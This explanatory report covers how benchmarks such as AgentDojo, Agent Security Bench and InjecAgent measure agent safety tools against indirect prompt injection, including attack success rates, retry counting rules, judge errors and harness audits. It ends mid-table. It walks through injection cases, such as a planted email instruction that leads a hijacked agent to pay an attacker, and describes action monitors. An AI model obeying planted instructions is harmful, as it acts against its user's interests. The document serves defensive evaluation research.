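# Standards of Evidence for Benchmark Tests of AI Agent Safety Tools

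## Agent safety tools and the benchmarks that test them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools such as email, file storage or payments. A safety tool is anything a developer adds to an agent to prevent, block or flag harmful actions, such as an extra paragraph in the prompt or a separate program that checks each payment. Developers usually support claims about their safety tools with scores on benchmarks, which are shared collections of simulated tasks and attacks. A typical claim is that attacks succeeded in 3% of cases with a filter in place, compared with 45% without it.

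A drop in successful attacks is hard to interpret. The safety tool may be stopping them, but the same drop appears if the agent has mostly stopped acting or if the attacks were too weak to begin with. What must a developer show to support the claim that a tool makes agents safer?

### How an agent works and how an injection redirects it

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) describes an agent's work as a loop of eight stages: perception of the request, retrieval of stored information, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation of the result, and reflection. Simple agents skip some of these. Most agents repeat the middle stages (choose an action, execute it, read the result) many times within one task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) includes the power to modify an environment in its definition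 of an agent. This power makes an agent's mistakes more serious than a chatbot's.

A model calls tools by exchanging text with the program around it. The program puts a description of each available tool in the prompt, with its name and the arguments it takes. The model reads the user's request and writes a call, such as the name of a payment function with an amount and an account number. The program executes the call and appends the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another call or a final answer.

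Text that an agent reads, such as a stranger's email, is appended to the model's input in the same form as the user's request. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models lack a formal way to tell instructions from data. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in material that the agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. The agent may then carry them out with the user's own permissions. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the resulting problem agent hijacking. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or the user's account. A threat model describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources, and a test result holds only for the threat model the test represents.

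### Where safety tools sit in the loop

Protective prompts change the text the model reads. Some enclose tool results in special marks and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them, while others repeat the user's request after every tool result. These prompts require few resources, but they work only to the extent that the model follows them.

Filters sit between the agent and its software tools. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, built one for each direction. Before a tool runs the agent's call, the first filter removes private data that the user's task does not require. The second removes suspicious instructions from the tool's result before the agent receives it. Other filters are detectors, which classify a tool result as clean or contaminated and abort the run if it is contaminated.

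An action monitor runs later, after the agent chooses an action and before the action is executed. The monitor in *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a small language model that receives the user's request, the tool descriptions, the history of the run and the proposed call, and classifies the call as safe or unsafe. Some monitors can also refer the action to the user.

Model training changes the language model itself so that it follows injected instructions less often. This requires access to the model's weights or to a training service, which a developer who rents a model may not have. Training also complicates the comparison because evaluators cannot switch the safety tool off. The natural baseline (the system with which a safety tool is compared) is instead the model before training.

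Permission and data-flow systems restrict what the agent can do, regardless of what the model decides. The simplest version, included in AgentDojo, has the model pick the software tools it needs before it reads any untrusted material, and withholds the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails then cannot send one. This fails when the user's task and the attack need the same software tools, which Debenedetti and colleagues found in 17% of their test cases. More elaborate systems check each call against a list of permitted recipients, or split the work between a privileged model that sees the user's request and a quarantined model that reads untrusted content. CaMeL, a much-cited system that splits the work this way, needs its own interpreter to enforce its policies.

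In the 274 papers that Shahriar and colleagues surveyed, most defences intervene before the model computes its response, and a minority monitor afterwards.

### One test case from request to verdict

A test case is one user task, with or without an attack, in a defined environment. In an invented example much like real benchmark cases, a user tells an agent to pay an electricity bill that arrived by email. The harness is the software that sets up test cases, runs the agent on them and scores the results. Here it creates a mock bank account and a mock inbox containing a bill for 84 euros. In the attack version, it also plants an instruction in the email to transfer 900 euros to the attacker's account.

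The unprotected agent opens the email, reads the bill and the planted instruction, and makes both payments. When the run ends, the harness inspects the bank account. The utility company has received its 84 euros, so the user's task counts as done. The attacker has also received 900 euros, so the verdict, meaning the outcome recorded for one test case in one run, is "attack succeeded". The rule behind this verdict has to specify the attacker's account, since a rule that checked only whether the agent used the payment function would count the electricity payment as an attack. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) likewise defines attack success by both the software tool and its arguments.

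A filter that cleans tool results deletes the planted sentence, the agent pays 84 euros, and the harness records a failed attack and a completed task. An action monitor can produce the same two outcomes. The agent follows the planted instruction and proposes both payments, and the monitor allows the 84-euro payment and blocks the other. A detector that aborts the run on reading the email also defeats the attack, but it leaves the bill unpaid. The three safety tools are equally good if judged only by whether the attack failed.

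The harness can also run the case with nothing planted in the email. A detector that tends to flag payment demands may flag the genuine bill and stop the agent from completing a task it would have completed without the detector.

### AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent

AgentDojo, first released in 2024, simulates four environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Its designers wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, then paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment:

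| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The later version that Bhagwatkar and colleagues used has 949 security cases. The 320 extra cases match what eight more attacker goals would add across the 40 workspace tasks. Each user task and attacker goal has a short program that checks whether it was achieved by inspecting the state of the environment and, for user tasks, the agent's answer as well. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred such programs to an LLM judge (a language model that decides whether an outcome counts as safe or successful) because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They also intended AgentDojo to be a framework to which others could add attacks and defences, and others have done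 so. According to the documentation of Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version in a UK government evaluation library, the US AI Safety Institute extended the benchmark for a joint exercise with its British counterpart.

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is broader. It covers attacks on the user's prompt, on tool results, on the agent's memory and on its system prompt, across ten scenarios such as finance and e-commerce. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) describes ASB's setting for injections that arrive through tools, which has 400 cases. Each of the ten scenarios has an agent with two ordinary software tools, and in each case the harness adds one of 40 attacker tools written for that scenario. If the agent calls the attacker tool, the tool returns a text stating the attacker's goal, and the scorer looks for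 this text in the transcript. The user's task counts as complete if the agent has called all the software tools that the task requires.

The attacker in Agent Security Bench can add a new tool to the agent's toolkit, whereas the attacker in AgentDojo can only write content that the agent will read. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) notes that AgentDojo contains no malicious tools and that its attacks misuse the ordinary ones. A safety tool that inspects tool results for planted instructions may therefore do well against AgentDojo's attacker but have little to detect when the attacker adds a tool, as in Agent Security Bench.

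The third benchmark, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), is narrower. It combines 17 user cases with 62 attacker cases to make 1,054 test cases. Of the attacker cases, 30 aim at direct harm, such as an unauthorised payment, and 32 at theft of private data. Each test starts after the agent's first tool call, which is assumed to be correct. The harness gives the agent the contaminated result of that call and records what it does next. A direct-harm attack succeeds if the agent calls the harmful tool once, while data theft requires the agent to fetch the data and then send it to the attacker. Because the agent never works through the user's task, InjecAgent does not measure task completion, although Zhan, Liang and colleagues did rate the relevance and clarity of responses. A safety tool that blocked every action would therefore get a perfect score.

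The results published with these benchmarks are now out of date. In 2024, an agent built on GPT-4o completed 69% of AgentDojo's user tasks when not under attack, and 48% of the attacks on it succeeded. On Agent Security Bench, injections through tool results succeeded in about 28% of cases on average over 13 models, and none of three protective prompts changed that average by much more than three points. InjecAgent's basic attacks succeeded against GPT-4 24% of the time. Some recent models resist nearly all such attacks. *GRAD* (2026) reports one success in 70 AgentDojo attack runs against an unprotected agent on DeepSeek Flash, although the attack text verifiably reached the agent every time, and *aiAuthZ* (2026) found no successful attacks in 20 banking cases for either of two current models. But 25% of AgentDojo's attacks still succeeded against the unprotected agent of Zheng and colleagues,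 which used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The number of attacks left for a safety tool to prevent therefore varies widely among current models.

### From verdicts to rates

Verdicts become evidence once somebody adds them up. Four rates recur in the literature:

Attack success rate (ASR) = attack cases in which the attacker's goal was met ÷ all attack cases

Benign utility = user tasks completed with no attack present ÷ all user tasks run without an attack

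Utility under attack = attack cases in which the agent completed the user's task ÷ all attack cases

False positive rate = legitimate actions or tasks that the safety tool blocked or flagged ÷ all legitimate actions or tasks that it checked

The effect of a safety tool on security is then the ASR with the tool minus the ASR without it, so a negative number means the tool reduced successful attacks. *CT0* (2026) ran 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks each, for a total of 64 attack cases. Without protection, 16 of the 64 attacks succeeded (25%), and the agent completed 23 of the 32 tasks when no attack was present (72%). One guard model cut the successful attacks to 4 (6%), an effect of about −19 percentage points, but it also cut the completed tasks to 13 (41%). A second guard model did better on both measures, with 2 successful attacks and 22 completed tasks. A simple pattern-matching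 guard stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 18 of 64 user tasks under attack, compared with 42 without protection.

Papers sometimes define the same metric differently. Debenedetti and colleagues count a case towards utility under attack only if the agent solves the user's task and causes no adversarial side effects. Bhagwatkar and colleagues define it as the share of user tasks solved while injected content is present. The unprotected agent that paid both the electricity company and the attacker scores zero under the first definition and one under the second.

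The unit of a false positive rate matters because rates measured in different units can differ widely. Zhang and colleagues compute the rate over pieces of data, as the share of clean data that a detector wrongly flags. An action monitor has a rate per action, but users notice the rate per task. The monitor of Zheng and colleagues checked about four calls per AgentDojo task. If a monitor wrongly blocked 2% of legitimate calls, and its errors were independent and each ended the task, nearly 8% of four-call tasks would fail. In the banking test of *aiAuthZ*, a strict list of permitted payees blocked one legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and that single error lowered benign utility from 100% to 80%.

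### Recorded transcripts and live agents

All these rates except the last require the agent to run with the safety tool attached. For many published scores, researchers instead collect transcripts of past agent runs, label each as safe or unsafe, show them to the safety tool, and count how often its judgment matches the label. This method takes few resources, and every safety tool sees identical material. In a live test, the safety tool's decisions affect what the agent does next.

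*SafeMCP* (2026) offers a sensible rule for when researchers can test a safety tool on recorded runs, which is cheaper than testing it live. A guard that can only stop a run makes a yes-or-no decision about an action the agent has already proposed, so cutting off the recorded run at that point shows what would have happened live. Researchers have to test a safety tool live if it makes the agent try again or takes software tools away from it, because the run would then differ from the recorded one.

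Even when a benchmark tests a guard that only stops runs, each transcript must end at the point where the guard would have to decide. *HINTBench* (2026) compared models' judgments of complete transcripts with their judgments of transcripts that ended at the first risky action. The best model's average F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 80 on the complete transcripts and 64 on the shortened ones. A model that sees the complete transcript can recognise harm from its consequences, but a deployed monitor has to decide before those consequences appear.

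Zheng and colleagues tested the same safety tools on recorded material and on a live agent, and the ranking changed. On completed transcripts, ShieldAgent-THU, a model trained to guard agents, judged 76.4% correctly and the general-purpose model Qwen3-4B judged 70.5% correctly. With a live agent on AgentDojo, the ASR was 18.1% under ShieldAgent-THU and 12.3% under Qwen3-4B, and the agent also completed more of its benign tasks under Qwen3-4B (93.0% against 85.3%). Choosing by transcript accuracy would therefore have meant picking the worse monitor for this agent. Results on recorded single steps, where the model judges one proposed action, did agree with the live result, with Qwen3-4B scoring 79.3% and ShieldAgent-THU 60.8%. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that recordings are more informative the closer they are to the decision the safety tool will face in use.

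A recording cannot show how an agent would react to being stopped. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) put a guard model into a simulated web agent, where it checked each proposed action against a policy, blocked any that violated it, and triggered a retry. The share of tasks that the agent completed within the policy rose from 10.2% to 16.3%, a relative gain of 60%. More than four in five tasks were still either unfinished or finished in violation of the policy, which the guard's accuracy on recorded actions could not have revealed.

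## Measurement theory: when two attack success rates can be compared

A developer who tests a safety tool on a live agent gets two ASRs, one with the tool and one without it. Subtracting one from the other makes sense only if both measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, argues that published comparisons often fail this requirement. The paper takes its method from the social sciences, where researchers have to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as how democratic a country is. Its running example is jailbreaking, which means getting a chat model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

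### Estimates and the quantities behind them

Chouldechova and colleagues start from an imagined clinical trial. Researchers randomly assign patients to the standard treatment or a new one, and after three years 40% of the first group and 65% of the second are alive. The claim that a larger share survived under the new treatment is descriptive. It is true, but it covers only the people in the trial. The claim that the new treatment would keep more patients alive in general is inferential, because it uses the two percentages to estimate survival rates in a wider population the researchers never observed. The claim that the new treatment is superior is evaluative. A doctor could accept the inferential claim and still reject this one, because three-year survival leaves out side effects and cost.

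A developer who reports that attacks succeeded in 3% of cases with a filter and 45% without it usually wants readers to accept that the harness recorded fewer successes on these test cases, that the filter would also stop other attacks of the same sort, and that agents are therefore safer with it. Only the first claim, which is descriptive, follows from the numbers alone.

Statisticians call the unobserved quantity behind an estimate the estimand. For an ASR, the estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds, and this probability has no definite value until somebody specifies a threat model. Chouldechova and colleagues build theirs from a criterion of success, a distribution of attack goals and a set of conditions. The criterion, s, equals 1 if an outcome really is harmful in the relevant sense and 0 otherwise. The distribution, D, describes which things attackers try to achieve and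 how often they try each. The conditions, C, cover what the attacker knows, can reach and can spend. With one attempt per goal, the estimand is

α = P(s = 1), for a goal drawn at random from D and pursued under conditions C

A harness cannot apply s or D directly, so it replaces s with a judge (a person, a short program or an LLM) and D with a finite list of goals. The ASR is the share of these goals that the judge marks as successful.

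In the electricity-bill example, s could define success as money reaching an account the user never approved. D could be the mix of thefts and data leaks that bank customers face, and C could let the attacker write one email without knowing which filter the agent uses. With a different s, D or C, the same agent has a different α.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the two estimands be comparable. Measurement validity requires that each ASR accurately measure its estimand. If either condition fails, a larger benchmark doesn't fix the problem, and confidence intervals don't reveal it because they describe the effect of chance.

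### Conceptual coherence

Two attack success rates can't be compared directly when one attack gets more tries per request than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, whose jailbreaking method scored 89% against a chat model while an established rival scored 31%. Huang's team generated 392 responses per request with their own method and scored the most promising one, but generated only one response per request with the rival. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the gap doesn't establish which method is more effective.

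Baselines can have the same mismatch. Junjie Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreaking methods about 50 tries per request but sent each unmodified request only once. Against the model Llama 2 7B Chat, 31% of the unmodified requests succeeded, while the best method scored 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request 50 times, with the model's responses set to be unusually random, 83% succeeded at least once. The two studies used different judges, but much of the methods' apparent strength may have come from the retries.

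Results for safety tools can also differ in what they count as success. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) sorts attack cases into four outcomes: the model refuses, it delivers part of the malicious content, a safety layer intercepts the attack, or the attack gets through. The breach rate is the share of cases with any outcome except refusal, and the penetration rate is the share in which the attack gets through. An action monitor that only blocks calls can lower the penetration rate but not the breach rate, because the model has already complied with the attack by the time the monitor acts. Comparing the monitor's penetration rate with the breach rate of a model trained to refuse would unfairly favor the monitor.

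According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), the web agent benchmark WASP distinguishes an attacker's partial progress from a completed goal. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports partial success in up to 86% of WASP cases, although agents often weren't capable enough to finish the attacker's task. A more capable model could therefore have a higher rate of completed attacks without being easier to deceive. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a large public competition, also covers whether the attack stays hidden from the user, which AgentDojo doesn't test.

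Model developers have not settled on one quantity either. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in 2026 and found that Anthropic had reported results for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI had reported a single score for GPT-5.5 on an internal test with known attacks, and Meta had used AgentDojo. These figures cannot be used to rank the three companies' models.

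### How counting rules change the score

Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of success each time the attacker tries it. With one attempt per test case, the expected ASR is 5%. If the attacker gets 50 attempts and any success counts, the attack fails only when all 50 attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.95^50, or about 8%. The ASR is then about 92%. For k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p,

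P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, its success rate rises to 92% when a case counts as successful if any of 50 independent attempts succeeds, though the agent and the attack are the same. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a case as successful only if every attempt succeeds, to measure how consistently an attack works. Under that rule, the same attack would score practically zero over 50 attempts.

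The counting rule also affects how useful a safety tool appears, even when the developer applies the same rule with and without it. Take an invented filter that halves the chance of success per attempt, from 5% to 2.5%:

| Attempts per case (any success counts) | ASR without filter | ASR with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 99.4% |

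The filter prevents half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed when the attacker gets one attempt per case, but almost none when the attacker gets 200. Both comparisons make sense, but they apply to different attackers. Someone who can send the agent a new email every hour is closer to the 200-attempt case, while someone whose first failure would alert the user is closer to the one-attempt case.

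Two attack success rates can be compared only if they are measured over the same number of attempts. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and in 78.6% of cases within 200 attempts. With safeguards, they succeeded in 57.1% of cases within 200 attempts. Comparing the 57.1% with the 17.8% would wrongly suggest that the safeguards tripled the risk.

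The formula cannot convert one published score into another, because it holds only if p is the same in every test case. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead gives each request its own success probability. If attacks always succeed in 5% of cases and never in the rest, the ASR stays at 5% however many times the attacker tries. More generally, if attempts are independent within each case, variation in p between cases makes the ASR lower than the formula predicts from the average p.

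Published results fit this pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a report from NIST's AI centre, the average ASR over five attacker goals rose from 57% to 80% when the evaluators tried each attack 25 times. The formula gives almost exactly 100%.

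Evaluators therefore have to run both systems with the same number of attempts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes an attack success rate of 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol with one attempt and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 within 15. The unequal numbers of attempts make the two systems look similar. Within 15 attempts, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, ten times that of Opus 5.

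Changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two jailbreaking methods. The first scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, and the second scored 32% with one. When both were allowed at most five responses, the first scored 16% and the second 66%. The new limit also reduced the number of separate searches the first method could run, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

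### Measurement validity and the choice of attack goals

Two ASRs with comparable estimands can still be poor measurements of them. One cause is a list of goals that doesn't represent the harm in question. Junjie Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and judged that complying would clearly violate it for one request, might violate it for seven and clearly would not for two. Many of the requests asked whether the model could do something forbidden, without giving it enough detail to do it. A high ASR on such a list is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

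Attacker goals for agents vary even more in seriousness. The five goals in CAISI's test ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom, and their success rates differed widely. The average ASR over such goals depends on the proportion of each kind in the benchmark. Suppose that 80% of attacks requesting a harmless email and 20% of attacks requesting a payment succeed against an unprotected agent, and that a filter stops all of the email attacks and none of the payment attacks. The filter cuts the ASR from 74% to 2% on a benchmark with nine email goals for every payment goal, but only from 26% to 18% if the proportions are reversed, even though 20% of payment attacks still succeed in both cases.

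The mix of test cases in a benchmark often depends on how its designers built it. In AgentDojo, office workspace tasks account for 38% of the original security cases. If all the cases added in the later version are also workspace tasks, that share rises to 59%. A filter that works better on workspace tasks than on banking tasks would then score better on the later version without having improved.

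Scoring each attacker goal separately avoids some of this problem, but the scores may not be comparable with each other. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that benchmark designers rarely match difficulty across categories of harm. A higher ASR for data theft than for payments may only mean that the designers wrote easier data-theft cases.

### Measurement validity and imperfect judges

A judge makes two kinds of error. Let h be the share of truly successful attacks that the judge counts as successful, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successful. If α is the true probability of success, then on average

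ASR = h × α + f × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. These ASRs would result if the judge had h = 76% and f = 16% on the first system, and h = 90% and f = 30% on the second. Equal accuracy is not enough for a fair comparison, because the judge can make different mistakes on each system.

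A safety tool can cause such a difference by changing the text that the judge reads. Suppose a monitor has no effect, and attacks succeed 20% of the time with or without it. Without the monitor, an LLM judge has h = 95% and f = 5%, so the expected ASR is 23%. With the monitor, the transcripts contain notices about blocked actions, and the judge more often labels attacks as failed. If h drops to 60% and f stays at 5%, the expected ASR is 16%, and the monitor appears to have prevented about 30% of the successful attacks.

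Judges do differ this much in practice. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one family of attacks on three small chat models had an ASR of 96.0% when a program searched the responses for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when an LLM judge assessed whether they gave convincing help. For one of the models, the researchers read the 50 selected responses and found that 31 merely restated the request, without refusing or giving a harmful answer.

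*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels and found that their accuracy was often close to chance and varied with the model and the attack. One judge was right on 45% of one model's responses to unmodified requests and 58% of another's. The sample contained only responses that a different judge had already flagged as harmful, which made them harder to judge than ordinary responses, so the low accuracy may not generalise. The variation between models matters more here because it can bias a comparison of attack success rates.

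Judge errors also accumulate when a case counts as a success if any of many attempts succeeds. A judge with a false alarm rate of f = 1% that assesses 50 independent attempts per case would produce an ASR of nearly 40% for an agent that no attack hijacked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found a case in which the attack with the highest reported ASR relied on extensive sampling and had the lowest ASR after correction for false alarms.

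Some disagreements arise because the judge applies a different criterion of success. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared two customer-service agents on retail tasks, and its judges assessed task success, not safety. The GPT-4o agent scored 9 points lower than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent on a check of the final database, but almost 18 points higher when GPT-6 Sol was the judge. The written policy told agents not to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. The Claude agent broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-6 Sol often cited the rule when it rejected that agent's work. The database check did not test for this. A safety judge could disagree with a benchmark's own check in the same way if the judge penalised an agent for mentioning an injected instruction and the check penalised only carrying it out.

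### What agents add: actions, arguments and state

The two conditions apply unchanged to agents, but the criterion of success needs more information. For a chat model, s depends on a request and a response, but for an agent it has to cover which calls the program executed and with what arguments, whether the user had authorised those calls, and how the environment changed. The choice of criterion can greatly change the ASR. On identical records, *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* obtained an ASR of 21.7% by checking only the tool's name and 1.2% by also checking its arguments.

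*Labels Are Not Endpoints* (Ahmed and Abbas, 2026) proposes a fuller criterion for attack success. An agent's use of an unauthorised tool, argument or destination counts as an attempted hijack. The hijack succeeds only if the agent completes a forbidden objective that the evaluators specified in advance. Theft of protected data, the most serious outcome, counts only if the content that arrived at the destination matches the content that left the source.

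They also describe a simple test for scoring bias. The evaluator rescores the same record of the agent's behaviour after changing only the label that identifies the experimental condition, and the verdict must stay the same. The scorer in their earlier experiment failed this test, and they had to change 58 attack verdicts to benign. For a safety tool, the equivalent is to score runs without knowing whether the tool was on. Notices about blocked actions in a transcript can reveal this, so checking the bank account is safer than having a judge read the transcript.

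The goals D also have to be described as pairs of user tasks and attacker goals, because an attack on an agent always accompanies a user task. The conditions C have to state where the attacker can place text and what the agent can operate. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time in a graphical interface, but all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. C should also fix the starting state. If the harness doesn't restore the bank account between attempts, a second attempt may fail only because the first one emptied it.

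### Tracking one product over time

A developer might argue that buyers comparing rival products need this rigor, but that rough numbers are good enough to show whether one product is improving. An earlier version of the argument, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova et al., 2024), said that ASRs generally should not be compared "across time, settings, or systems". The 2025 paper replaces this advice with the two conditions, and a developer who tracks one product can meet the first fairly easily by keeping the threat model and counting rule fixed. On Gray Swan's test, for example, the ASR within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

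Measurement validity is harder to maintain because a test can lose it without changing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that ends up in the training data of a system's next version. A filter's developer can create the same problem by writing rules to catch the test cases the filter missed, which lowers the ASR even if the filter is no better against other attacks. A fixed set of attacks may also stop representing what attackers would try. CAISI measured an ASR of 11% on one model with the strongest existing attack and 81% with a new attack developed for that model.

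A fixed judge can also make different errors on each new version. Li used three LLM judges to assess 35 coding agents and compared their verdicts with the results of running the code. The broad rankings agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.79, but comparisons between successive versions were less reliable. In 8 of 60 such comparisons, a judge's verdicts showed a significant improvement that running the code did not confirm. After one update, the share of solved problems fell by 0.4 points, while two judges' verdicts showed gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. The judges also accepted a larger share of the failed solutions from stronger agents, which would tend to exaggerate progress.

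Correcting for the judge's known errors made the comparison less accurate. When Li adjusted the new version's score using error rates measured on the old version, the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that evaluators cannot generally assume a judge's error rates on one agent apply to another.

Rough tracking is still reasonable when the change is large and the scoring does not depend on a language model. If a filter's ASR falls from 40% to 5% on an unchanged test that its developers did not use to improve it, and a program scores the attacks by checking the state of the environment, the filter has very probably become better at stopping those attacks. A fall from 5% to 3% according to an LLM judge is much weaker evidence of improvement. Li's results support checking both versions' scores on a sample of the same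 tasks against a more reliable standard before deciding which version to release.

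## Audits of test software and scoring rules

An ASR also depends on whether the harness works as intended. A harness that never plants an attack, or that counts ordinary behaviour as a successful attack, still produces a normal-looking percentage. Researchers find such faults by reading the code and comparing the harness's scores with records of what the agent did.

### The "Silent Failures" audit

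In September 2026 the independent researcher Animesh Shaw published *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, an audit of one benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The paper describes four faults but doesn't name the benchmark.

The harness failed to deliver 39 of the 43 attacks. Each attack case had a text field describing where to plant the injection, but the code recognised only four exact phrases. If the field contained anything else, the harness planted nothing and gave no warning. It still ran those 39 cases and counted them as different attacks, although in each one the agent read the default contents of a shared environment, which included the same fixed injection.

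The scoring rule checked only the names of the tools the agent called, so a database query that the user had asked for could count as a successful attack. Shaw rescored the saved records of 258 attack runs and found 56 successes (21.7%) under the name-only rule and 3 (1.2%) under the rule that also checked arguments, which are the rates mentioned earlier. Under the name-only rule, a safety tool that blocked the user's own queries would have appeared to prevent attacks.

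The harness also counted failures against safety tools that had not caused them. All cases shared a few emails, a few files and one database table, which lacked material that many legitimate tasks required. When an agent failed because a file didn't exist, the harness recorded a false rejection, meaning that the safety tool had wrongly stopped a legitimate task. It also recorded one when a model couldn't write valid tool calls at all. Even the agent with no safety tool had a high false rejection rate.

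Shaw's replacement harness reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The harness counts a legitimate task as a false rejection whenever the agent doesn't call all the required tools, so even an unprotected agent on GPT-5.6 Terra has a false rejection rate of 7.7%. The rate was 11.5% when an LLM judge reviewed each call, so the judge accounts for only about 4 of those 11.5 points.

Finally, the original harness saved percentages but no records of individual runs, so nobody could have discovered the other faults from the published results. Correcting the scores would require rerunning the agents.

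The paper's most dramatic correction is less certain than the rescoring. Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 62.8% on the original benchmark and 0% with the replacement harness. The model read the injected text in 41 of the 43 cases and never followed it. But these were new runs with different attacks, because the new harness delivered the 39 that had been missing. Shaw describes the new attacks as subtler than the fixed injection, so the model may still be vulnerable to the cruder one.

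### Checks before a run

Shaw distinguishes a test case that runs without errors from one that can measure what it is supposed to measure. In the replacement harness, every case has its own emails, files and database, and gives an exact address for the injection. The harness refuses to start unless a case passes these checks:

- The address exists in the environment.
- The user's task requires the agent to read the material at that address.
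- The attacker's goal refers to tools and database columns that exist, so that the attack can succeed.
- The environment contains what the agent needs to complete the user's task.

For the electricity bill, the checks would confirm that the inbox contains the email with the planted instruction, that the agent has to open this email to find the bill, that the agent has a payment tool, and that the amount and account number are still legible.

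These checks show that the agent could encounter the attack, but an evaluator needs the record of the run to find out whether it did. The new harness therefore saves every call with its arguments and result, any decision by the safety tool, and the reason for the verdict. Shaw can also use these records to recalculate how an LLM judge would perform at other thresholds without running the agent again.

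The replacement checks arguments when it scores attacks, but it counts a user's task as complete if the agent called the right tools, regardless of their arguments. An agent that paid the electricity company the wrong amount would pass.

One person carried out the audit, which covered one benchmark and five tools. Readers can't inspect the original code because the benchmark is unnamed, and Shaw is withholding the full set of attacks until the final version of the paper. The audit shows that such faults can occur together and greatly distort a score, but not how common they are.

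### Faults in AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent

Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined three public benchmarks while testing their own filters on them. In AgentDojo, some injections overwrite material the agent needs. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injection has replaced the amount and account number. An agent that ignores the attack still can't pay, so utility under attack falls for a reason unrelated to the agent or its safety tool.

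Some other AgentDojo checks are too strict. In one Slack task, the agent must send an article summary to a colleague, and the harness marks the task complete only if her inbox gains exactly one message. A hijacked agent that sends her the summary and the attacker's link fails this check, even though she received the summary.

After repairs to both kinds of fault, GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%, while its ASR stayed at about 34%. The safety filter that cleans tool results seemed to raise utility under attack by 7 points in the original version, but raised it by 0.4 points in the repaired version.

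Restoring the overwritten bill is clearly a repair. Relaxing the inbox check is more debatable, because AgentDojo's utility under attack is meant to exclude runs with adversarial side effects. The change partly replaces that metric with a different one.

The main fault in Agent Security Bench concerns the attacker's tool. The agent divides each task into steps and selects tools for each step. The harness then adds the attacker's tool to the selection, even if the agent did not choose it, and counts any call to it as a successful attack. In the version by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, the agent chooses freely from the full set of tools, which still includes the attacker's. The change affected three unprotected models very differently:

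| Model | ASR in the original | ASR in the revised version |
|---|---|---|
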